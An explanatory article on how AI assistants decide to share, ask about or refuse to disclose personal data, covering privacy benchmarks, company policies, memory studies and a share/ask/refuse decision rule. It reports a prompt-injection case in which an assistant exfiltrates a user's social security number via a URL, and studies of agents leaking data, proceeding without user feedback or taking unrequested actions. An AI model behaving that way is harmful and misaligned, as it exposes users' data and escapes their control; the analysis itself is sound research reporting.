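That seems an acceptable compromise for an assistant, because a test can usefully measure whether the assistant behaves as people expect without settling whether their expectations are justified. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu accept that parts of the theory can be useful on their own, provided researchers don't claim to have measured contextual integrity.

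They also criticise the nine projects for not checking whether rewording a question changes a model's answer. IDP-Bench, which asks each question in five ways, found that answers about other people's data depended heavily on the wording.

### How current are the models?

| Test | Most recent models tested | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ConfAIde | GPT-4, Llama 2, Mixtral | Several generations old |
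| IDP-Bench | Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 | Open models from 2024 |
| CIMemories | GPT-5 | At least one generation old |
| MPCI-Bench | GPT-5, Mistral Large 3 | At least one generation old |
| *Got a Secret?* | GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro | At least one generation old |
| PrivacyAlign | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro | About one generation old |
| AgentCIScope | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash | Slightly behind the newest |

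AgentCIScope is the best guide to the assistants people use now, although it predates OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, both released in November 2026.

Leak rates from different tests can't show whether models are improving, because the tasks differ so much. Comparisons within a single test are mixed. GPT-5 leaked far fewer images than GPT-4o in MPCI-Bench, but Gemini 3.8 Flash leaked slightly more often than Gemini 3.7 Flash in AgentCIScope, and both Flash models leaked more than the older but larger Gemini 3.1 Pro. A newer model may therefore be no safer with Nadia's data than the one it replaces.

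## What disclosure limits have AI companies set?

AI companies set their firmest limits on revealing other people's private details and on handling passwords and card numbers. An assistant usually has to ask users before sending their details to an outside party, though users can often relax that requirement. The limits on what an assistant remembers are the weakest, and OpenAI's have become less clear since 2024.

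OpenAI publishes unusually specific rules. Its *Model Spec*, dated 27 October 2025, describes how its models should behave. The company revised it in August 2026, but the changes listed in the *Model Release Notes* concern topics such as teenagers and false premises, not privacy. OpenAI's help pages describe what ChatGPT's settings do. They show only relative dates, such as "Updated: 7 days ago", so it's hard to tell when a rule changed.

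Anthropic relies more on its model's judgement. Its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, lists privacy among the values Claude should weigh and has few rules about particular data types. One firmer rule is that Claude shouldn't help businesses illegally collect data from users of the products they build on it.

### Sending the user's data elsewhere

OpenAI wants its models to treat a user's messages, files and connected accounts as confidential by default. Before a model passes sensitive data to a tool, meaning a program such as a browser or an email service, it should check:

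- how sensitive the information is
- whether the recipient is trustworthy, and whether its reply will contain sensitive information
- what else the tool will do
- whether the user agreed to this disclosure or would expect it as part of the task

If the model is unsure how sensitive the data is or whether it can trust the tool, it should ask the user or avoid the interaction. These checks cover most of the factors used in contextual integrity to judge a flow of information. They don't cover whom the data describes, but a separate rule protects other people.

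In one of OpenAI's examples, a user tells the assistant to run customer feedback through an outside research service and post a summary on a public blog. The approved response is to find out what the feedback contains, remove identifying details, show the user a draft, and check how the service handles data. Carrying out the request immediately counts as a violation.

OpenAI's definition of information flow also includes changing a file's sharing settings and approving a connection between accounts. This is sensible because an assistant that makes a folder public discloses its contents without sending anyone a message.

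Outsiders can also try to trick an assistant into disclosing data. In one example of what an assistant should not do, it follows instructions embedded in other text and opens a web address that contains the user's social security number and income. Whoever runs the site could receive both as soon as the assistant requests the page, so asking the user afterward would be too late. OpenAI's models should therefore treat instructions in web pages and files as information rather than orders, unless the user has authorized the models to follow them.

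Settings add a second layer of control. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four levels for connected apps:

- **Always ask:** ChatGPT asks before reading information or changing anything.
- **Allow read actions:** It reads freely but asks before making changes.
- **Allow low-risk actions:** It also makes minor changes without asking.
- **Allow all actions:** It doesn't ask. OpenAI warns that this carries elevated risk and offers it only for some apps and accounts.

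ChatGPT actions that may need extra review include sending an email, making a purchase, and sharing "sensitive personal, financial, health, or identity information". ChatGPT may refuse some of these without asking the user to approve them. Location isn't on the list, so it's unclear whether Nadia's coordinates would count as sensitive. The approval prompt shows the app and the proposed action, but Nadia would still have to notice any mention of her fever in an otherwise ordinary email.

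An app can receive personal information even when ChatGPT uses it only to look something up. According to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*, the app may receive relevant parts of the conversation and, when permitted, relevant memories. ChatGPT may also put remembered details, such as the user's location or diet, into a web search. A search for fertility clinics near a particular street sends information out, though someone who chooses "Allow read actions" may think of it as only bringing information in.

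### Passwords and payments

OpenAI increasingly relies on systems that keep passwords and card numbers from the model. ChatGPT can operate a browser that runs on OpenAI's servers. When a website requires a password, the user types it into a secure form that the model can't see, according to MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*. A second model first checks the sign-in request for signs of phishing. The browser doesn't store the password, but it keeps cookies that let it return to the account later.

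ChatGPT Wallet gives the shop a substitute for the card number, so neither the shop nor the AI agent sees the real one, according to OpenAI's release notes of 13 November 2026. The user reviews the shop, items, total and card, then approves the purchase with their face or fingerprint. It is available only to some American subscribers so far.

This protects a password better than telling the model to be careful does, because the model never has the password and so can't leak it. But it doesn't protect the information in the account. Once Nadia has signed in to her bank, the agent can read her balance and recent payments, including one to a clinic.

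OpenAI has also replaced some refusals with requests for approval. At its launch in 2025, ChatGPT agent would refuse high-risk tasks such as bank transfers, and the user had to supervise it while it sent an email (ITPro's *Everything you need to know about OpenAI's new agent for ChatGPT*). An earlier OpenAI help page limited ChatGPT's newer cloud browser to websites that didn't require sign-in or payment. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* now suggests having the browser sign in to a utility account and compare plans.

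Anthropic and Google have described similar rules for their browser agents. When Anthropic began testing Claude for Chrome in August 2025, Claude asked users before publishing anything, buying anything or sharing personal data, and Anthropic blocked it from financial websites. In December 2025, Google said that Gemini's agent in Chrome would ask users before visiting banking or medical sites, signing in with a saved password, paying or sending a message. Either company may have changed these rules since.

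The ChatGPT extension on Apple devices is off by default, and Apple promises in *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy* to ask users before "any of your information is shared". This is simpler than a rule that depends on the type of data, and it covers every type.

Campaigners doubt that approval prompts give people as much control as companies suggest. In *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy*, Privacy International questions OpenAI's assurance that "you're always in control", and worries that agents will share personal data on an unprecedented scale and store it out of the user's reach. The *ChatGPT Agent* entry in the AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted by MIT, records that the agent can ask for feedback but sometimes carries on if the user gives none.

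### Revealing other people's details

OpenAI's rule about other people is stricter. Its models must not provide private or sensitive information about someone, even if it is already online. This is a "root" rule, which neither users nor the businesses that build on OpenAI's models can override.

OpenAI's rule depends partly on context. If a user in Toronto asks for the mayor's phone number, the assistant should give the office number. If the user then asks for her personal mobile number, it should decline and offer to help the user get in touch through official channels. It must also give out the contact details of estate agents, who want customers to find them.

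In another example, a user wants to propose a business partnership and asks for the emails, home addresses, phone numbers, social security numbers and card details of everyone at a company. The assistant should refuse to provide the private details, but because the user's goal is legitimate, it should also suggest a better way to approach the company.

OpenAI makes an exception for material that the user provides, reasoning that the user already has the information, so rearranging it adds little risk. If someone uploads an alumni directory and asks for a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers, the assistant should make one. It should assume that the user has the right to share the file, but it may not fill in missing details.

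That reasoning is convincing for an alumni directory, but less so for a leaked customer database, which is much more useful to a stalker when sorted by street. The exception may also cover the old email thread about the medical leave of Nadia's colleague. Elsewhere, OpenAI counts material from connected accounts as user-provided content, which suggests that ChatGPT could summarise the thread for her, though the examples don't settle the question.

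Companies have restricted identifying people in photos more than identifying where photos were taken. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, Claude won't name people in images, and OpenAI has trained its models to refuse to identify private individuals from photos. In April 2025, people began using OpenAI's o3 model to work out where photos were taken. OpenAI responded that its models had safeguards against revealing private information and identifying private individuals, but it didn't prohibit guessing locations. A model that won't look up someone's address might therefore still help find their home from a photo of the view.

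### Remembering what users confide

When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's memory in February 2024, it said it was taking steps to steer the assistant away from "proactively remembering sensitive information, like your health details", unless the user explicitly asked (OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*). An OpenAI representative told Fortune (2024) that the feature was also designed to refuse to save passwords and passport numbers.

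OpenAI's current position is less clear. A help page about ChatGPT's annual summary still states that OpenAI trains ChatGPT not to remember health details unless asked. *Memory in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's main page on the subject, omits this. It warns that sensitive information "can appear in Memory if you share it" and advises users to check their settings. Both could be true, since training reduces a behaviour without eliminating it, but someone who read only the first page would expect more protection than the second describes.

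The original promise would also protect users less now. In 2024, ChatGPT's memory was mainly a list of short notes, but it can now also draw on past conversations, saved files and connected accounts such as Gmail. Even if ChatGPT never writes a note about Nadia's fever, it may find the conversation in which she mentioned it.

Users can control what ChatGPT raises, but mostly one item at a time. Selecting "Don't mention this again" reduces future references to a fact without deleting its source. Deleting a conversation doesn't necessarily delete a memory saved from it. People who don't want ChatGPT to remember a conversation can use a temporary chat. In January 2026, when Google let Gemini personalise answers using people's Google apps, it set a limit that covers whole topics, saying that Gemini would aim not to make unprompted assumptions about sensitive matters such as health.

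A ban on remembering health information would have drawbacks. Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) describes a woman who asked ChatGPT which vaccinations she needed for a trip. A nurse had suggested four. ChatGPT suggested a fifth based on lab results the woman had uploaded earlier, and the nurse agreed.

OpenAI has separate rules for its connected health feature. In its health privacy policy, OpenAI promises not to use data synced from a user's health accounts to train its main models or target adverts. But depending on the user's settings, it may use conversations that refer to this data to improve its models. If Nadia asks why her temperature has been high for twelve nights, OpenAI promises not to train its main models on the synced readings, but it may use her question and the answer to improve its models unless she turns off model improvement.

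### Where the rules leave gaps

The table summarises OpenAI's rules. "General rule" means OpenAI has no specific rule for that type of data, so the model must decide whether the data counts as private or sensitive.

| Data type | Sending the user's own | Revealing someone else's | Remembering the user's own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passwords | User enters them in a form hidden from the model | General rule | Designed in 2024 to refuse |
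| Card details | Wallet hides them, and the user approves each purchase | Refuse | Users told not to enter them |
| Social security number | Ask or refuse | Refuse | No specific rule |
| Home address and personal phone number | Ask | Refuse | No specific rule |
| Health information | Ask or refuse | General rule | Help pages differ |
| Precise location | Ask | General rule | No specific rule, and may be used in searches |
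| Religion, politics and sexuality | Ask | General rule | No specific rule |

"Ask" describes the default, which some permission settings relax. For example, OpenAI says that ChatGPT asks for confirmation before sharing personal information when it uses a website's tools. The advice about card details comes from OpenAI, which tells customers not to enter card numbers, security codes or PINs in conversations or files.

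AI companies give passwords and card details the most elaborate protection, which matches how sensitive people rate them. Card numbers are easy to replace, so the reason for protecting them is probably commercial. Few people would let an agent shop for them if it might leak their card details.

The rules on home addresses follow the harm that disclosure can cause more closely than people's ratings of sensitivity. OpenAI's models must refuse to reveal an address, just as they must refuse to reveal a social security number, although people rate addresses as much less sensitive.

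Location is a larger gap, given the harm that exposing it can do. OpenAI doesn't name location, travel bookings, religion or sexuality among the data that may need extra review. The general rules could cover all of these, but only if the model detects the danger, and the agents that Guo and colleagues tested leaked bookings far more often than card numbers.

The rules also apply to one action at a time. None of the four checks covers what data the recipient already has, so they could miss that the wellness app is accumulating temperature readings. A user who selects "Always allow" may never see the later requests.

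### Do the assistants follow the rules?

OpenAI's models don't reliably follow the company's disclosure limits. OpenAI acknowledges in its Model Spec that its released models don't yet fully match the document, and in March 2026 it called the document partly "a target for where we want model behavior to go". In tests designed to provoke leaks, agents running GPT-6 Astra disclosed protected information in more than a third of tasks.

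The best-known exposure of AI conversations came from a sharing feature, not a model's judgement. ChatGPT users could create a public link to a conversation, and in 2025 a checkbox let them make it discoverable by search engines. In July 2025 the magazine Fast Company found almost 4,500 shared conversations through Google, some about mental health and relationships. The links didn't display users' names, but some people had typed in details that could identify them. OpenAI removed the option within days and worked with search engines to take the conversations down.

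Each user had ticked the box, so OpenAI could say they had consented, but many seem to have thought they were only sending a link to a friend. A month later, Forbes reported that Google had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. Grok's share button had published them without warning users that search engines could find them. The remedy in both cases was to change the share feature, since training either model to be more discreet would have made no difference.

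Memory involves both kinds of failure, because the model chooses what to save and the product lets it save without asking. Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* examined 12,112 saved memories from 766 people who donated their ChatGPT data. GPT-5 labelled what each memory contained, and about 65% recorded nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a way of working.

The table shows some of the rest.

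| What ChatGPT had saved | Memories |
|---|---|
| Names | 1,770 |
| Identifying details about someone other than the user | 703 |
| Locations | 509, including 29 as precise as a postcode or address |
| Medical records | 23 |
| Passwords and similar | 6 |

Two of the six password memories contained working credentials copied word for word: a database username with its password, and an access token for an analytics service. OpenAI's 2024 design should have prevented the first. The medical memories included lists of psychiatric drugs with their doses. These failures are rare, at about one memory in 500 for medical records, but a single one can harm the person concerned.

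Users had explicitly requested only 0.6% of the memories, or about 73. The 23 medical memories could all be among these, in which case OpenAI's policy would allow them, but ChatGPT more likely saved at least some of them without being asked. Garimella calls the analysis a first pass and accepts that some results may be wrong. The analysis also doesn't show whether newer models behave better.

A larger share of users, more than a quarter of the 766, had at least one memory about another person. These memories included details such as a child's name and age, a spouse's employer or an ex-partner's behaviour. OpenAI's strict rule on other people's privacy covers what ChatGPT reveals when asked, but doesn't stop it from keeping notes about a user's family. Those people can't see or delete the notes, and probably don't know they exist.

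Saved memories can also identify someone when combined. In Garimella's analysis, 83% of the 577 people with three or more memories were at medium risk of being identified from those memories alone, and 2% were at high risk. Stored memories can become disclosures to outsiders when ChatGPT passes relevant ones to a connected app.

Users may find the newer kind of memory harder to check. Garimella studied saved notes, which users can read one by one. The newer kind shows a summary, which OpenAI warns may omit details that are less relevant or "unsuitable for the summary". Nadia could read the whole summary and find no mention of her fever, and ChatGPT could still bring it up in June.

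## When should an assistant share, ask or refuse?

An assistant should share information when the disclosure is probably appropriate and a mistake would do little harm. It should ask when there is real doubt and the user is likely to spot a mistake. It should refuse when a mistake would be serious and the user, if asked, would probably approve the disclosure anyway. The main designs for applying these rules differ in who or what judges each request.

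### A fixed list of data types

The simplest design gives each data type a fixed response. For example, the assistant might always send the user's name, ask before sending a home address and never send a password. Anyone who reads these rules can predict what the assistant will do.

Language models are also fairly good at recognising which entry on a list applies. In *Privacy Conductor*, six models sorted 105 invented clinic documents into categories such as financial records and sensitive clinical records, and chose the right category for 78–86% of them.

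A fixed list of data types leads an assistant to the same decision whether Nadia's doctor or her manager asks for her temperature. It therefore works best for the few types, such as passwords, that an assistant should share with hardly anyone.

### A model that reasons about each flow

Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, who work at Google, built an assistant that fills in online forms and judges each field separately. They compared four versions:

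- **Self-censoring:** One model fills in the form, with instructions to leave inappropriate fields blank.
- **Yes-or-no supervisor:** A separate query to the model decides whether to fill in each field. The part that writes the answers sees only the approved fields.
- **Reasoning supervisor:** The supervisor explains its reasoning before it decides.
- **Contextual integrity supervisor:** The supervisor first completes an "information flow card". The card records the five parameters of the flow, its purpose, the setting and how the people involved are related.

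A supervisor can also decide to ask the user.

The researchers tested these versions on invented users and 14 kinds of form, from newsletter subscriptions to applications for a bank account. Eight people judged which of 51 data types each form needed. The researchers counted a data type as necessary only if none of the eight disagreed, unless a law settled the matter. About a quarter of the final labels were "unsure", which meant the assistant should ask the user.

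The table shows each version's leakage (unnecessary fields filled in) and usefulness (necessary fields filled in correctly).

| Version | Gemini Ultra: leakage, usefulness | Gemini Pro: leakage, usefulness | Mistral Small: leakage, usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-censoring | 21%, 79% | 46%, 71% | 77%, 72% |
| Yes-or-no supervisor | 3%, 82% | 1%, 66% | 38%, 84% |
| Reasoning supervisor | 2%, 79% | 0%, 56% | 27%, 79% |
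| Contextual integrity supervisor | 1%, 86% | 4%, 72% | 6%, 81% |

For the Gemini models, most of the improvement came from separating the decision to share from filling in the form. The card mattered most for Mistral Small, the weakest of the three at protecting privacy. With Gemini Pro, the reasoning supervisor leaked nothing, but the assistant left out 44% of the information the forms needed.

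Forms are an easy test, though. Each field asks for one data type, and the form states its purpose, whereas an email can reveal something in passing. The assistant judged each field separately, so it couldn't detect that a zip code, birth date and gender together would identify someone. None of the forms came from a fraudster. The models tested are several generations old, but newer ones still leak protected information in harder tests.

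### Fixed rules about roles and relationships

*Privacy Conductor* describes a system in which an ordinary program, rather than the model, decides whether a document can be shared. It is for organisations such as clinics, whose staff use an AI assistant to find documents. Each document has a label stating what it contains and which roles may receive it. Before the assistant sees a document, the program checks the label against the asker's role. If the document is about a particular person, the program also checks whether the asker has been assigned to that person. A doctor can therefore read her own patient's chart but not the chart of a colleague's patient, and she can't read either while doing administrative work.

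If any check fails, the program withholds the document from the assistant, which therefore can't leak it. The checks don't depend on how the request is worded, so a persuasive story doesn't change the result.

The researchers tested the program on every combination of 24 people and 105 documents. With labels written by hand, it made all 2,520 decisions as the policy required, approving 259 requests. The test did not assess whether the policy's rules are good.

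When language models wrote the labels instead, the results were worse for every model. Depending on the model, the program wrongly approved 9 to 64 requests and wrongly blocked 26 to 100. GPT-5.4's labels led to the fewest wrong approvals but the most wrong blocks. The models were much worse at deciding who should receive a document than at describing what was in it. The best model matched the official list of permitted roles for 80% of the documents, and the worst for 23%.

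One person wrote the official labels, so some of these differences may be reasonable disagreements. But the models were also inconsistent. When the researchers had each model label the same documents five times, between 13 and 124 of the 2,520 decisions changed. In a separate test on disclosures from American health privacy cases, the most accurate model was right 88% of the time, but it approved 11 of the 20 disclosures that the law prohibited.

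Fixed rules suit a clinic, where everyone has a known role, better than they suit Nadia's life. She deals with taxi firms, old friends and strangers on online marketplaces, and nobody has written a policy for all of them. A system that refuses whenever no rule applies would send nothing to a taxi firm she hadn't used before. It would also have to identify who was asking, which is often the hardest part for a personal assistant. *Privacy Conductor* assumes another system has already checked this.

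The results suggest a sensible division of labour in which a model describes the data and the request, and fixed rules that a person has approved determine the outcome in the cases they cover. The researchers recommend something similar for organisations but haven't tested it.

### Adjusting to the user

Users differ in what they want shared, even when the recipient and purpose are the same. *Personalized Privacy Control in LLMs via Attention Head Intervention* (Kim, Yang and Jung, 2026) gives the example of a hotel booking. Some guests would want the assistant to mention a disability so that the hotel can prepare, and others would not.

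Models don't always follow a user's stated preferences. Kim and colleagues gave small models written instructions, such as to share only contact details. Under that instruction, Gemma-3-4B shared 41% of the items it should have withheld and withheld 38% of those it should have shared. Qwen2.5-7B shared only 3% of what it should have withheld, but withheld 76% of what it should have shared.

The researchers then adjusted the parts of each model that seemed to track the user's instructions. Gemma's error rates fell to 4% and 7%, and Qwen's to 2% and 19%. The adjustment requires access to the model's internal workings, and the researchers tested it only on small models. Larger models may follow written instructions better without it.

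An assistant could also learn from a user's earlier decisions. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 Americans to train an imaginary assistant by deciding what it could share. Their system predicted these decisions from the person's other answers and those of similar people. It was right 85% of the time overall and 94% of the time on its high-confidence predictions. When it had none of a person's earlier answers, it was right 67% of the time.

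But an accurate prediction of what someone will approve can reproduce their mistakes. When a request was for data the task didn't need, participants shared it 78% of the time if they wrongly thought it was necessary, and about 38% of the time if they correctly thought it wasn't. They also withheld data that tasks did need, including social security numbers in 46% of cases.

### A rule for choosing

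*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Eric Horvitz, 1999) worked out when software should act, ask or do nothing. Its example was LookOut, a Microsoft program that read incoming email and estimated the chance that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut opened the calendar and filled in the details if the chance was high, asked the user if it was in between, and did nothing if it was low. The two thresholds came from comparing the expected value of each option, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

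The same method works for disclosures. It needs five quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the flow is inappropriate.
- *H* is the harm if it is inappropriate and goes ahead.
- *B* is the benefit if it is appropriate and goes ahead.
- *C* is the cost of asking, including the interruption and delay.
- *e* is the chance that the user approves an inappropriate flow.

The three options are then worth:

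**Share = (1 − p)B − pH**

**Ask = (1 − p)B − epH − C**

**Refuse = 0**

Asking gives the same benefit as sharing under the rule's assumption that users never reject an appropriate flow. It reduces the expected harm from *pH* to *epH*, because harm occurs only if the flow is inappropriate and the user approves it anyway. Refusing is the baseline for evaluating both options.

Asking is therefore better than sharing when (1 − e)pH is greater than C, that is, when the harm the user is expected to prevent exceeds the burden of asking. Asking is better than refusing when (1 − p)B is greater than epH + C.

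A sensitivity ranking mainly helps to estimate *H*. The recipient and purpose mainly determine *p*, though a dangerous recipient also raises *H*.

Here are three invented cases, each with a benefit of 10 and a penalty of 1 for asking. In the first, Nadia's doctor requests one temperature reading. In the second, someone her assistant doesn't recognise claims to be meeting her and requests her live location. In the third, an advertising app requests months of nightly temperature readings.

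| Case | p | H | e | Share | Ask | Refuse | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One temperature reading to her doctor | 0.02 | 5 | 0.1 | 9.7 | 8.79 | 0 | Share |
| Live location to an unknown contact | 0.3 | 50 | 0.1 | −8 | 4.5 | 0 | Ask |
| Months of temperature readings to an advertising app | 0.6 | 100 | 0.5 | −56 | −27 | 0 | Refuse |

In the second case, the expected benefit is 0.7 × 10 = 7. Sharing without asking has an expected harm of 0.3 × 50 = 15, so the net value is −8. If the assistant asks, Nadia would approve only one inappropriate request in ten, so the expected harm falls to 1.5. The net value is then 4.5, after subtracting the burden of asking.

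The first and third cases both involve temperature but get opposite answers, because a long series can reveal far more than one reading and an advertiser has less reason to have it. If the assistant judged each night's reading separately, with a benefit of 1 and a harm of 0.5, sharing each one would be worth 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1. The assistant would then approve every reading and end up sending the whole series, which it should have refused to share.

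No assistant can measure these quantities precisely, but some decisions don't require precision. For example, the assistant should share the reading with the doctor without asking first unless the chance that the flow is inappropriate is above 22%, about eleven times the estimate in the table.

Users sometimes reject appropriate flows, as the withheld social security numbers show. The simple rule assumes they never do, so it overstates the value of asking. If Nadia rejected 46% of appropriate requests, asking about her location would be worth about 1.3 instead of 4.5, which is still better than refusing.

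### When asking stops protecting the user

In the location case, asking is better than refusing only if *e* is below 0.4. In the advertising case, *e* would have to be below 0.05, so Nadia would have to catch at least 19 out of 20 inappropriate requests.

She is unlikely to be that careful, because people approve disclosures that seem harmless to them. Suppose the advertising app offers a benefit of 10, and she thinks sharing her temperature data could cause a harm of at most 5. She would approve the request even if she were sure of that harm, but the true harm is 100. So *e* tends to be high when people underestimate the harm, which is also when asking protects them least.

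The next table shows how this changes the thresholds when the harm is 50, the benefit is still 10 and the penalty for asking is still 1.

| Chance that the user approves an inappropriate flow | Share if p is | Ask if p is | Refuse if p is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Below 2% | 2–60% | Above 60% |
| 40% | Below 3% | 3–30% | Above 30% |
| 80% | Below 10% | 10–18% | Above 18% |
| 95% | Below 17% | Never | Above 17% |

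As users become worse at spotting inappropriate requests, asking is the best option in fewer cases. When users miss 95% of these requests, asking is never the best option, because the burden of the prompt outweighs the little harm it prevents. The assistant should then decide for itself whether to share or refuse.

In experiments, *e* is often well above the 10% in the location example. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 Americans who didn't work in software to supervise an imaginary assistant through a day of errands. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or posting publicly that the user was travelling.

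People who had to review every action approved 40% of the seven unrequested actions. Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant then asked, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions. Yan concludes that "ask" is "not a neutral compromise", because it only postpones the decision.

The 67% figure probably exaggerates the effect of the rules. People who chose "never" didn't see those requests, so only the more permissive participants did, and Yan recruited some of this group separately. Some of the unrequested actions were also fairly harmless, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight. For the three that involved private information, the approval rates were about 30% and 61%. Asking about Nadia's location would still be better than refusing if the rate were 30%, but not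 if it were 61%.

The participants had nothing real at stake, but another experiment let its participants judge harm for themselves. In *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI* (Zhang, Guo and Li, 2024), 300 people wrote a message, such as a reply to their mother's question about work. They then compared it with an AI agent's version, which included confidential details, and afterwards rated how harmful revealing those details would be.

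The rate of harmful disclosures was 15.7% in the participants' own drafts. It would have risen to 38.4% if everyone who preferred the agent's version had sent it, and to 55.0% if those who liked both had also sent the agent's. Many participants judged the drafts on qualities such as tone and didn't notice the leak. This suggests that an assistant should ask about the sensitive detail itself, not just show the user a finished email and a "send" button.

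### People get used to permission prompts

Permission prompts become less effective when they are frequent. The best evidence comes from programmers, whose AI agents ask permission to run commands and change files. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those requests are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't show that people are careless.

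Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers and replaced one prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Testers rejected about 17% of these requests early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In the decision rule, *e* rose from about 0.83 to 0.95. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures don't directly show the same person becoming less careful. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing most prompts with an automatic check. Even so, 5% is a very low rejection rate for such dangerous commands.

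Programmers describe the same habit. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, surveyed 115 software practitioners. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, about 48% said they read the requests carefully, 21% approved them by default, and 34% had become less careful over time. The researchers warn against treating repeated approvals as a settled preference, since the person may just be tired of being asked. An assistant that learned from Nadia's approvals could conclude that she was happy to share her location when she had only stopped reading the requests.

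Poorly worded permission prompts make it harder for users to review what an agent does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports involving AI agents and files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the action would do, and in 80 the user had let the agent act without asking. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that users have to supervise the agent while pursuing their own goal, which leaves less attention for either. Commercial products don't yet solve these problems. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, compared five commercial agents with 21 proposed permission systems and found large gaps in usability, transparency and user control.

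Asking therefore also makes later prompts less effective. If Nadia's assistant asks about every harmless reading that her doctor requests, she will be less likely to notice when a stranger wants her location. It should save its questions for cases where her answer could change the outcome, and tell her who wants the data, why, and what they could learn from it.

The assistant also needs a rule for when the user doesn't answer. LookOut waited for a while, then apologised and disappeared. If the user doesn't answer about the unknown contact, the assistant should likewise not share, because sharing without her answer is worth −8.

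### Is refusing paternalistic?

One objection to refusing is that it treats Nadia like a child, because the data is hers and the assistant should let her choose whether to trade her temperature readings for a discount.

The objection would be decisive if refusing prevented her from sharing the data, but she can still send it herself. The assistant refuses only to send it at an outsider's request or to show her an approval button while she is busy with something else.

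Her instructions also change the calculation. Suppose she reads about the advertising app and tells the assistant to send her readings. That is good evidence that she wants the exchange, so *p* might fall from 0.6 to 0.1. Sharing is then worth 9 − 10 = −1 and asking is worth 9 − 5 − 1 = 3, so the assistant should explain what the readings could reveal and ask her to confirm. If she already understands this and doesn't mind, *p* is lower still and the assistant can send them without asking.

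Users can also set the values themselves. Horvitz let LookOut's users change either the value of each outcome or the thresholds for asking and acting. Nadia could tell her assistant that she cares little about who sees her heart rate but a lot about who sees her location. This is still somewhat paternalistic, because the assistant acts on an estimate of when she would make a mistake. That is easier to justify when she would make the mistake because she doesn't know what the data reveals than when she has just made an unusual choice.

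### What about refusing too much?

An assistant that refuses too often is useless, and can be dangerous. Suppose Nadia is unconscious and an ambulance crew needs her medical history. The assistant can't ask her, and refusing could kill her, so the benefit of sharing might be 1,000 on the same scale. With a 2% chance that the request is inappropriate and a harm of 50, sharing is worth 979. Because the rule compares each option with refusing, *B* has to include any harm that sharing would prevent.

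In less urgent cases, the assistant can often share less instead of refusing or asking. Suppose the unknown contact only needs to know which part of the city Nadia is in. Naming the district might reduce the benefit from 10 to 8 and the harm from 50 to 2. Sharing it would be worth 5.6 − 0.6 = 5, slightly better than asking her about her exact location, and it wouldn't interrupt her.

### Why the user can't consent for someone else

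When the information is about another person, the user's approval no longer works as a check. If Nadia asks for her former partner's new address, she will approve the disclosure whether or not it is appropriate, so *e* is 1. The value of asking her to confirm is then (1 − p)B − pH − C, which is the value of sharing minus the burden of the question. Asking her can never be the best option, because it prevents no harm.

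Even a well-meaning user may not know what is at stake for the person whose information is shared. In one of Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, the user is helping a friend with a job opportunity, and the agent's draft reveals another candidate's traumatic experience.

Adding up benefits and harms also lets one person's gain outweigh another's loss. If Nadia would gain enough from reading about her colleague's medical leave, the formula would allow it despite the harm to him. That trade might be acceptable if the loss were also hers, but not when it is someone else's. The assistant should check whether a norm allows the disclosure before it weighs benefits against harms. For example, it is normal to give a courier a friend's address to deliver a present, or to tell a host about a guest's nut allergy. The two conditions in *Privacy Conductor*, a suitable role and a real connection to the person,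 are a good starting point for this check.

If no norm clearly allows the disclosure, the assistant should ask the person the information is about. If it can't ask, it should refuse, unless someone is in immediate danger and the information would help.
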